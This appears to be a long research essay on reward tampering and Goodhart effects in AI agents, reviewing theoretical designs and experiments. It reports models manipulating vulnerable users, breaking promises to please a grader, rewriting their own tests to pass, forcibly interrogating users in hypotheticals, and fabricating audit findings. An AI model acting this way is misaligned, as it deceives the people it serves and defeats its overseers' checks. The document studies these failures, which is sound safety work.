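An agent that learns its goals from people can affect what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists some of the ways. The agent could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or word the question ambiguously. It could also exploit inconsistencies in people's moral judgments. For example, people tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills someone and to pushing someone in front of it, so the agent could ask about whichever case supports the goal it prefers. In extreme cases, it could use bribes or threats.

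Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two goals, making cakes and causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which goal is right. It already knows the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, deaths keep half the weight and causing three of them scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent chooses not to ask.

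This agent scores each future with the values it would have in that future, as Dewey proposed. Scoring every future with its present values wouldn't help, because the agent would still have no reason to ask, like the drone that delivers a sandwich without checking where the person is.

Armstrong's remedy is a condition called conservation of expected ethics. For every action $a$ and every candidate utility function $u$,

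$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\text{ is correct})\mid a\big]=P(u\text{ is correct}).$$

The agent can still learn, since an answer may move its confidence from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the agent can't predict which. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already value cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

The condition isn't quite sufficient. Suppose the agent can make either three of one object or one of another, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make. It expects to be told that the harder one is the right goal. By symmetry, its expected confidence in each goal stays at 0.5, so the condition holds. But hearing the statement would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it has a reason not to listen. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, including which option is easier.

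### Uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea into a general test. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Such a learning process is riggable. In an unriggable process, no policy can change the average reward function that the agent expects to learn.

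Uninfluenceable learning meets a stricter condition. If $h$ is the agent's history, $\mu$ a possible environment and $R$ a reward function, then

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

In an uninfluenceable process, the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment. If the parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals something that was already true.

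If the parents' answers are independent coin tosses, the process is unriggable, since each parent is equally likely to name either career. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents would disagree, no fact about the world determines which career is right until the child asks one of them.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. For example, suppose a chess program will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and will get its reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for white and black without swapping the sides. Each function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the program now gets its reward for losing, which is much easier than winning.

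### Treating the intended reward as a hidden fact

One way to make learning uninfluenceable is direct learning. The agent tries to maximize the intended reward, $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, which it never observes, and treats whatever the user says or does as evidence about $\Theta_*$. The user's data $D_2$ then affect the reward only through the agent's own later decision:

$$D_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3.$$

Under assumptions like those for the current-reward-function agent, a direct learner's only instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user's tile as soon as possible and disregards a source it knows to be unreliable.

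To learn from the data, the agent needs a likelihood, $P(D_{t+1}\mid\Theta_*,S_t,A_t)$, which gives the probability of each thing the user might say, given the intended reward function and what the agent has done. The designer must specify this likelihood because the agent never sees $\Theta_*$ and so can't learn it from experience. Designers often assume that people usually pick the better option and make occasional errors, but this doesn't describe a user whom the agent has pressured.

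For example, suppose the agent considers diamonds and rocks equally likely to be the goal, and badgers the user until they say "rocks". If the likelihood correctly implies that a badgered user would say "rocks" whatever the goal was, the agent's confidence in rocks stays at 50%. If the agent instead treats the answer as honest and 90% reliable, its confidence rises to 90%, and it learns the wrong goal. This can happen even though the design has removed the incentive to influence the answer, because the agent may have badgered the user for some other reason while its model implied that badgering made no difference to what they said.

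Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to design an agent without requiring the designer to describe how tampering corrupts evidence. Their agent treats rewards as evidence about a hidden utility function. It estimates both the probability $B(r\mid s)$ that it will receive reward $r$ in state $s$ and the probability $C(r\mid s)$ that $s$ deserves that reward. These estimates should agree unless something has interfered with the reward. The agent may therefore take an action only if $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$ for every reward and every state that might result.

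Suppose a chess program assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1 and 1/3 to one that values losing at +1. Both value a neutral position at 0. Without the restriction, the program's best plan is to lose and make the reward sensor report 1, because it would then become certain of the second function and value its defeat at 1. The restriction excludes this plan because the program would be certain to receive a reward of 1, but it assigns only a 1/3 probability to a lost game deserving that reward.

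For permitted actions, Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent's expected value simplifies to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{u}C(u)\,u(s),$$

which contains only its present beliefs about the utility function. Losing is now worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position. In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum, whereas the restricted agent chose only permitted states, which in most settings had a working sensor.

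The designer needs a prior $C(u)$ that matches the agent's reward predictions when nothing has interfered with the reward, but doesn't need a list of forbidden tricks. How to specify such a prior reliably is an open problem. The proof also covers only one action and one reward, and it assumes the evaluator's utility function is fixed.

### What the person would have said

Another approach bases the reward on what the person would have said if the agent hadn't been in a position to influence them. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent that must maximize the reward function someone put in an envelope an hour ago can't change that function. If the agent must maximize the function that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. But if it must maximize the function people would have written had they never switched it on, writing its own doesn't help, because that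 gives no information about what they would have written.

This construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In the version Everitt and colleagues analyze, the designer chooses a fixed safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent then maximizes the reward function it predicts that policy would have produced. If the user updates the reward function in a stable way, the agent can learn to make this prediction from experience, so the designer doesn't have to specify a likelihood.

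Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a grid version of the career example. Collecting money gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, collecting a stethoscope gives 1 if medicine is, and each move subtracts 0.1. The safe policy was to visit the mother, so her answer defined the right career. A standard agent instead adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first, and gave the careers equal weight if it asked neither.

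| What the agent knows about the answers | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

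When the standard agent already knows the answer to a question, it wastes moves asking if the answer is favorable and avoids asking if it isn't. The counterfactual agent does neither. But its advantage in the bottom row depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the safe policy had been to visit the father, his answer would have defined the right career, so choosing a safe policy can include choosing whose judgment defines it.

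The counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. This seems especially awkward when the user is reacting to a problem the agent caused.

### Incentives that remain

A direct learner still has a reason to find out what the user wants, as a counterfactual agent does to find out what the user would have said. This is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues note that it could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force. Suppose an agent thinks two goals are equally likely to be the user's and gets a reward of 1 for pursuing the right one. Its expected reward is 0.5 if it acts immediately and 1 if it finds out first, so it will use any method of finding out that reduces its reward by less than 0.5. If neither goal penalizes frightening the user, intimidation doesn't reduce its reward.

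Whether this is tampering is debatable, since the answers may be accurate. But a designer who assumed people would give feedback freely could reasonably say the agent had broken one of the conditions for a sound reward process.

Preventing tampering can also conflict with letting people correct the agent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal beforehand. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) says that remedies for feedback tampering either need full Bayesian or counterfactual reasoning or limit the user's ability to correct a bad reward function. Everitt and colleagues suggest as a compromise an agent that is TI-ignoring about its learning process, and so doesn't stop the user from replacing a faulty process with one that outputs the current reward function.

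Approval-directed agents avoid much of this by keeping a person in the loop. Demski sees them as an attempt to turn the hard problem into the easy one by using the human as the evaluation function. Decoupled approval protects the human's feedback from some kinds of corruption, but not from an agent that gradually persuades the human to approve of different things. The feedback would then still be sincere, and the channel carrying it could be working perfectly.

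Language models can learn to influence people in this way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A supervisor who sampled conversations at random would probably miss most of the manipulation.

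### When the person changes

Direct learning assumes that what the person wants is fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their dynamic-reward decision process, the person's state of mind, $\theta_t$, includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and determines how they would evaluate each action. It changes over time, and the AI system's actions can affect it.

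In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values more of them at +100 and being left alone at −100. A system that adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them compares the following totals over $H$ steps:

$$\text{influence: } -100+100(H-1)\qquad\qquad\text{do nothing: } 10H.$$

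Over two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time pursue roughly this objective.

An obvious fix is to score everything by Bob's initial judgment, much as a current-reward-function agent uses its present reward program. The system then leaves Bob alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns his preferences. In that case, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back in if he happens to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because the system will have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he will ask to remain one.

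Using the initial judgment doesn't always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write, and he will become a poet who hates his life.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The table shows what each recommends for Derek, and for Bob when he isn't yet a conspiracy theorist.

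| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Do nothing | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The one they would have had without the system | Do nothing | Influence |
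| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with no influence allowed | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring later steps | Do nothing | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every one the person could come to have | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Final reward is even more permissive than real-time reward, because it gives no weight to Bob's original objection. Natural shifts reward avoids some lock-in but doesn't help people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. Myopic reward favours clickbait, which pleases users now but loses their trust later. A privileged reward works if the designer picks the right one, but it is hard to know which one that is.

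The two objectives that leave both men alone are very cautious. Unambiguous desirability permits a policy only if the policy scores at least as well as inaction under every evaluation the person could come to have. In many situations only inaction qualifies. A tutor or therapist who followed this rule might be unable to do the job.

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after exercising she is glad it did. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's, so any formula that uses only those numbers must give the same answer for both. Many people would nudge Diana but not Bob, and they would have to justify the difference with something outside the model.

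Later work accepts this difficulty. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable" and aims to govern it responsibly rather than guarantee neutrality. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to whole populations. It criticizes methods that target fixed values or a user's apparent current preferences because they don't account for changes in people and society. This criticism counts against freezing preferences as a general solution, but it doesn't establish which changes a designer should accept.

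### Whether the incentive is gone

A defender of the removability argument can reply that choosing whose preferences count is a different problem from removing the incentive to change them. Once the designer has chosen Derek's initial judgment as the standard, the assistant gains nothing from making him hate poetry. His unhappiness is a side effect of getting what he wanted. Carroll and colleagues agree that using the initial reward removes "direct" incentives for influence, but they define incentives more broadly. On their definition, an incentive exists whenever every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Derek's case is therefore not a counterexample to Everitt and colleagues' claim about instrumental goals.

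The reply works for Derek but is harder to apply to Bob and Diana. Tampering is *inappropriate* influence, so until someone decides which of their judgments should count, it isn't clear whether a system that changes their minds is tampering or helping. A designer could remove every incentive to influence Diana, but that may also remove the reason for building the trainer. If the designer instead works out which influences are legitimate, they have specified the goal better, which these designs don't need to do according to the removability argument.

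The claim that designers can remove the incentive to tamper is therefore strongest when they already have the right standard, either as a program or as a record of what someone wanted. It extends to a hidden or counterfactual standard if they can also give the agent a sound way to learn about it. If the standard comes from a person whose views may legitimately change while the agent works for them, designers first have to decide which changes the agent may cause.

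## Do the designs hold for trained models?

Even if a designer has the right standard and has removed every incentive to tamper from the agent's objective, the agent may still tamper if it pursues something other than that objective. The guarantees for current-reward-function agents, belief-based rewards and direct learners apply to an agent that picks whichever plan scores highest by a given formula. The guarantee for decoupled approval concerns the average update during training. Neither kind of guarantee describes what a neural network will try to do after training. Developers adjust a network's parameters so that it earns more reward, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals can earn the same reward.

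### Objectives, reinforcement and goals

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which an agent is rewarded for collecting a coin that, during training, is always at the right-hand end of the level. The designer wants the agent to collect the coin, but the agent learns to run right. The learning algorithm makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did before the reward arrived, which includes both running right and touching the coin.

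*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports failures of this kind in agents trained on many varied games. More diverse training could help, because it gave the agent more chances to tell the reward apart from things that merely accompanied it.

A learning algorithm can also miss the behaviour its objective favours, because it reinforces only what the agent tries. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), language models have to open chests. A key usually works, and when it fails the models should switch to a hammer. When their initial training text showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions, the models learned to make it in 9 of 10 runs, and training closed 83% of the gap between their reward and that of the best possible policy. When the switch was rarer, the models hardly ever tried the hammer, so they got no reward for it. Training kept rewarding the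 key, and their already small probability of using the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half. By the same logic, an agent may never learn to tamper even if it would gain a lot by doing so.

Reinforcement can also spread habits that the objective doesn't mention. Suppose that a share $p$ of an agent's attempts have some trait, that these attempts earn $r_1$ on average, and that the others earn $r_0$. If training makes each attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the share changes by

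$$\Delta p=\frac{p(1-p)(r_1-r_0)}{\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all attempts. With $p=0.1$, $r_1=0.8$ and $r_0=0.5$, the share rises from 10% to about 15% in one round. It rises by the same amount whether the trait caused the higher reward or just tended to occur alongside it.

This is the selection term of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to features inside a language model that was learning to solve school math problems. The reward depended only on correct answers, but a feature's initial correlation with reward was still associated with the direction selection moved it. The size and course of the change varied between features.

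### Turner's objection and Demski's reply

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the usual account of tampering misdescribes reinforcement learning. In Turner's view, a trained agent is generally not trying to get reward. Each reward strengthens some of the computations that led to it. An agent rewarded for picking up litter may learn to recognize litter, look for it and put it in the bin without having any concept of reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) builds on this idea by proposing that researchers describe language models in terms of the computations that influence their actions and that gain or lose influence through selection.

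Turner therefore rejects Dewey's claim that reinforcement learners maximize observed reward by definition. Turner argues that a system whose goal isn't reward has no reason to take over the reward program, so the easy and hard problems of wireheading both wrongly assume that the system seeks reward. Turner thinks designers should ask which sequence of rewards will give a model good values, and is confident that skilful training on human feedback can produce them.

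Demski agrees that Dewey's explanation is wrong but thinks the problem remains. Training is supposed to make bad models less likely by giving them less reward than good ones. It can't do this to a model that correctly predicts how the reward is produced and acts on that prediction, because such a model always gets at least as much reward as an equally competent alternative.

Suppose the reward process favours the result the designer intended on 9,900 of 10,000 tasks. A model that aims at the intended result gets the reward on those 9,900, while an equally competent model that aims at whatever the process will reward gets it on all 10,000. If the designer corrects the other 100, the two models earn the same reward, so the feedback still gives no reason to prefer the first. The labelling problem for strawberries has the same structure.

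Turner replies that the order in which a model learns things matters. A model might come to care about diamonds before it knows anything about its training. If it later learns how the rewards work, it may already be getting so much reward that the updates are too small to give it a new goal. Demski tentatively disagrees, suggesting that in large networks the effect of an example may depend little on when it arrives, so that all the candidate goals are effectively present from the start. Demski allows that this may be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. Turner thinks it can't hold in general, because a model that cared about diamonds could in principle switch off its own learning before the rewards changed it.

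They also disagree about what competes during training. Demski treats training as a choice between hypotheses about where reward comes from. Turner doesn't think agents hold such hypotheses in a way that affects their motivation, and would ask only which influences inside the network make rewarded actions more likely.

If Turner is right, the claim that some designs leave no incentive to tamper is true of the formulas, but we can infer little from it about trained models. The designs would not be necessary to prevent tampering, because a network with a tamperable reward may never develop a tendency to tamper. They would not be sufficient either, since a network with a safe objective may have picked up that tendency from another source.

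Under ideal conditions, decoupled approval removes the extra reward that a model could get by tampering during training. But Demski argues that a model that aims for the supervisor's approval still does at least as well as one that aims to do the task well. Training could therefore produce a model that pursues approval for its own sake, and that model might tamper later, in a setting where decoupling no longer applies.

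### Models that side with their grader

Whether training produces models that care about reward is partly an empirical question. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Much like Demski, they point out that a reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

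To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Højmark and colleagues used documents rather than instructions because a capable model might disbelieve an odd instruction or recognize it as a test.

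They did this with versions of o3, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

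The differences are more informative than the separate rates, because both sets of documents discuss honesty and probably made the models more honest overall. Across 14 coding evaluations, models increasingly followed the grader's preferences about programming style over other people's, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Their choices between two other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later version was not just more suggestible.

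*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This doesn't refute the original finding, because Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training. But it does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models seek reward.

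The variety of the training may be part of the explanation. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1,000 updates, split evenly among the kinds of task. A habit that is useful for only one kind gets about 100 updates if there are 10 kinds, but only about one if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards is useful for every kind, so it can get up to 1,000 updates in either case, if what the model learns on one task carries over to the others.

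*Physics of RL* finds this pattern in a mathematical toy model. Enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

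These predictions are compatible with the earlier finding that variety helps agents learn the right goal. Variety exposes a mistaken goal only if some environment rewards the intended behaviour and not the mistaken one. Moving the coin exposes an agent that has learned to run right, but no environment can expose a competent reward-seeker this way, because it adapts to whatever the environment rewards.

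The o3 results don't show tampering, because the later version did what it believed its grader liked without interfering with the grader. But a model that wants to please its grader has a reason to tamper when it gets the chance, and Højmark and colleagues warn that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process. A model may also seek approval as a means to something else, such as stopping developers from modifying it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. If one of these motivations gave a model a reason to tamper, removing the reward it could gain by tampering wouldn't remove that reason.

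### From gaming to tampering

In Denison and colleagues' 2024 experiment, practice at gaming occasionally led language models to rewrite their own reward function. This suggests that gaming and tampering are related.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, adds that the spread from gaming to tampering persisted despite standard countermeasures. It rates the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", based on two studies that agree. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of harm. The low rates and artificial conditions in the studies weaken that evidence, and nobody had confirmed that the behaviour arises under natural conditions. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it doesn't show how later models behave.

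Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing the original model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour in the grader's favour by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for the version trained to cheat. This suggests a possible link between gaming and tampering. Practice at gaming may teach a model to treat the grader as separate from the task, which could then lead it to do either.

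Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied tampering directly by training two small language models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, to solve programming problems and letting them alter the program that tested their solutions. The instructions did not suggest altering it. A solution earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

The models tried to alter the tests from the first step, but their replacement tests still contained real checks, which their own solutions failed. After about 10 steps they mostly went back to solving the problems. They rarely succeeded, and after about 25 steps they returned to tampering, this time with tests that any solution would pass. Both models followed this pattern in all five repetitions.

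On easier problems, the larger model kept producing honest solutions, while the smaller one, which got fewer right, still ended up tampering. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models began tampering. The larger model still had an incentive to tamper on the easier problems, since tampering successfully every time would have earned the full reward, so its honesty there is hard to explain from the objective alone. It didn't learn to tamper because its honest solutions already earned enough reward.

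Wu and Tang also used pairs of everyday sentences, unrelated to programming, to identify a direction in the models' internal activity that corresponds to taking an illegitimate shortcut. This direction separated tampering from other attempts with a score of 97, where 50 is chance, and tracked tampering more closely than similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. This supports a shared cause for tampering and gaming, since gaming also involves illegitimate shortcuts. But the models had only one exploit available, so the experiment doesn't show whether gaming would produce the same activity.

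Wu and Tang then used the measure to reduce the reward for attempts that looked like shortcuts. They report that this suppresses tampering more robustly than blocking the direction while the model writes. This method is a penalty rather than a removal design, because altering the tests still produces a high reward before the deduction. They acknowledge that denying a model permission to change its tests is generally simpler.

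Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, make the fullest case for a shared cause. They argue that people want many things from a model, such as truthfulness, safety and an appropriate tone, and that an evaluator compresses these into a simple score. Different behaviours then get the same score, and optimization finds the ones that take less effort than doing the task. Their survey sorts these behaviours into four levels, from padding an answer to altering tests and tampering with rewards.

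Compression explains gaming better than it explains tampering. If an evaluator captured everything people want without compressing it, a model would have no evaluator errors to exploit. But a model that could change the evaluator's output could still get a high score without doing the task. Both failures may involve optimizing a score, but only gaming depends on the score being a poor summary of the goal.

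*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tests the gaming of proxy metrics and reward tampering in separate games, two of four that each contain a different loophole. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes. Their success in both games shows that reinforcement learning can teach both behaviours, but it doesn't show whether the behaviours have the same cause.

### Where gaming and tampering come apart

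A setting that stops one failure but not the other would show that the two differ in at least one respect. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) found such a setting in small grid worlds. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three artificial needs that grow at every step, and it relieves them by seeing new places, picking things up and opening doors. If $D_t$ is the sum of the squares of these needs, the agent earns $D_t-D_{t+1}$ for relieving them and up to 1 for reaching the goal.

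Relieving needs can earn only a limited amount, because over an episode of $T$ steps the terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le D_0=0.75.$$

Some agents could also press a button that set all their needs to zero. This is input tampering, because the needs are an input to the reward function. Pressing it can't raise the limit. On 200 sampled layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and then finishing the task, so an agent that maximized its reward would have reached the goal.

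The trained agents did not. With the button, 2 of 80 runs learned to solve DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Metoyer also counted the runs in which the agent gamed the task, mostly by dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the same need. The table also covers a second task, KeyCorridor, and normalization, a common training step that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

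| Task and growth of needs per step | Normalization | Runs that gamed, without the button | Runs that solved the task, without the button | Runs that solved the task, with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | On | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
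| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

When needs grew quickly in DoorKey, turning normalization off ended the gaming but did not help the agents with the button. But turning it off does not always stop gaming. When Metoyer replaced the limited reward with an unlimited bonus for each event, all 20 runs gamed the bonus even with normalization off.

The agents with the button hadn't exactly learned to tamper, either. Their actions stayed close to random. They pressed the button on 6% to 27% of steps, while an agent choosing uniformly among its seven actions would press it on about 14%. Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task, though their use of the button adjusted to how fast the needs grew. The experiment therefore separates gaming from a failure caused by the opportunity to tamper, rather than from a learned habit of tampering.

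Penalizing each press restored performance on the task. With normalization on and slow-growing needs, 1 of 20 runs succeeded with no penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. In a simplified version of the grid, the best policy gained only 0.012 from the button and stopped using it once the penalty passed 0.0114. The trained agents did far worse with the button, even though such a small gain suggests that it hardly matters. Analysing the objective correctly identified an incentive to tamper, but not how much harm the opportunity would do.

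A better reward can also reduce gaming that doesn't involve tampering with the reward process. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. With the first two rewards they tried, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model proved more robust, and they added models without hidden bad behaviour to keep false alarms rare. Even this isn't an entirely clear case of gaming without tampering, because an auditor that misreports its findings gives the judge false information, which resembles input tampering.

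The evidence that gaming and tampering have a common cause is compatible with the evidence that they differ, because the results from Denison and colleagues and from gpt-oss-120b concern where the behaviour comes from, and Metoyer's concern what stops it. A model that has learned to aim at its score may game or tamper, depending on which is available and which works. Blocking its access to the tests would stop the tampering but not the gaming, even if the same goal caused both.

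None of these experiments tests a removal design on a frontier-scale model. Højmark and colleagues studied a frontier model, but they measured its motives and didn't try to remove an incentive. Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval on agents in a simulated room, and Africa and Ting's models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Someone may have run a larger test, but these results don't show how the designs would work at that scale. A useful test would train two copies of a large model on the same flawed approval, one with decoupling and one without, and then change what each believes about its grader. If Demski's argument is right, decoupling could reduce tampering during training and still leave a model that sides with the grader.

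## Can the other Goodhart effects be removed in the same way?

The argument that removability sets tampering apart depends on the claim that no comparable design change removes the other Goodhart effects. As with the current-reward-function agent, a comparable change may alter how an agent compares or selects its options, but it has to keep the rule that turns outcomes into scores.

### Correcting for noise

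Regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise, has a standard statistical remedy. The agent ranks its options by the true value it expects given each score, not by the scores themselves. If true values have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and a score $y$ contains noise of variance $s^2$, then for normal distributions the expected true value is

$$\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(y-\mu).$$

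The fraction is called the shrinkage factor. The formula barely changes a precise measurement but moves a very noisy one almost all the way to the mean. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for improving language model prompts, applies the formula to its own results because the apparent total gain of 29.4% was biased upwards.

Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. An option with a score of 3 and noise of variance 1 has an expected true value of 3/2 = 1.5. A second option with a score of 2.2 and noise of variance 0.25 has an expected true value of 2.2/1.25 = 1.76, so the agent should choose the second. Accounting for the noise improves the agent's choice without changing the scores.

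The same correction matters when an institution admits everyone above a fixed score. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that this admits too many people from a group with noisier scores, and that those people are worse on average than the ones admitted from the other group. With the variances above and a bar of 2, about 7.9% of the noisier group gets in and 3.7% of the other group, although the groups are equally good. The average true value of those admitted is about 1.3 in the noisier group and 2.0 in the other. If the institution instead requires an expected true value of at least 1.5, it admits 1.7% of the noisier group and 4.7% of the other.

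Shrinkage reliably removes systematic disappointment, but it doesn't always improve the choice. Suppose someone chooses the best of four options whose scores all have noise of variance 1. The winner's score will average about 1.46, but its true value will average only 0.73. Shrinkage predicts 0.73, so on average the chooser gets what they expected. But it divides all four scores by two, which keeps them in the same order, so the chooser picks the same option as before. Someone who could see the true values would get 1.03 on average. The difference of 0.30 is the loss from noise, and it can't be recovered from these scores.

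How much can be recovered depends on how the noise is distributed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an example in which every score is the true value plus or minus 10, with equal probability. If true values have variance 1, a score of 9.2 almost certainly means a true value of −0.8, while a score of −8.5 means 1.5. An agent that knows this will choose the option that scored −8.5 and lose almost nothing to noise. Manheim and Garrabrant are therefore right that the regressional effect is unavoidable, in the sense that score and value will differ, but the difference need not do much harm.

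In practice the designer rarely knows the noise so well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it does better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the winning versions' measured advantage over the other candidates was too high by 5 points on average. Shrinkage brought the average advantage to within 0.6 points of the correct figure.

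Shrinkage also implies that a model should often reject an apparent improvement. Suppose rewrites lower performance by 2 points on average, and the noise has four times the variance of the rewrites' true effects. If the errors are independent, a rewrite is then worth keeping only if it appears to gain more than 2 × 4 = 8 points. Hu and Tang tested such rules, using a separate pilot run to estimate how good rewrites usually are. Over whole runs, the rules did not beat simply keeping whichever version scored higher, possibly because the models reused the same questions. A version that had won partly by luck therefore kept its inflated score and was hard to displace even without a stricter rule.

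Using a larger set of questions did more to narrow the gap between apparent and real performance. By the end of a run, the models' scores overstated their accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. But using more questions improves the proxy, which the designs that remove the incentive to tamper don't need to do.

### Optimizing less hard

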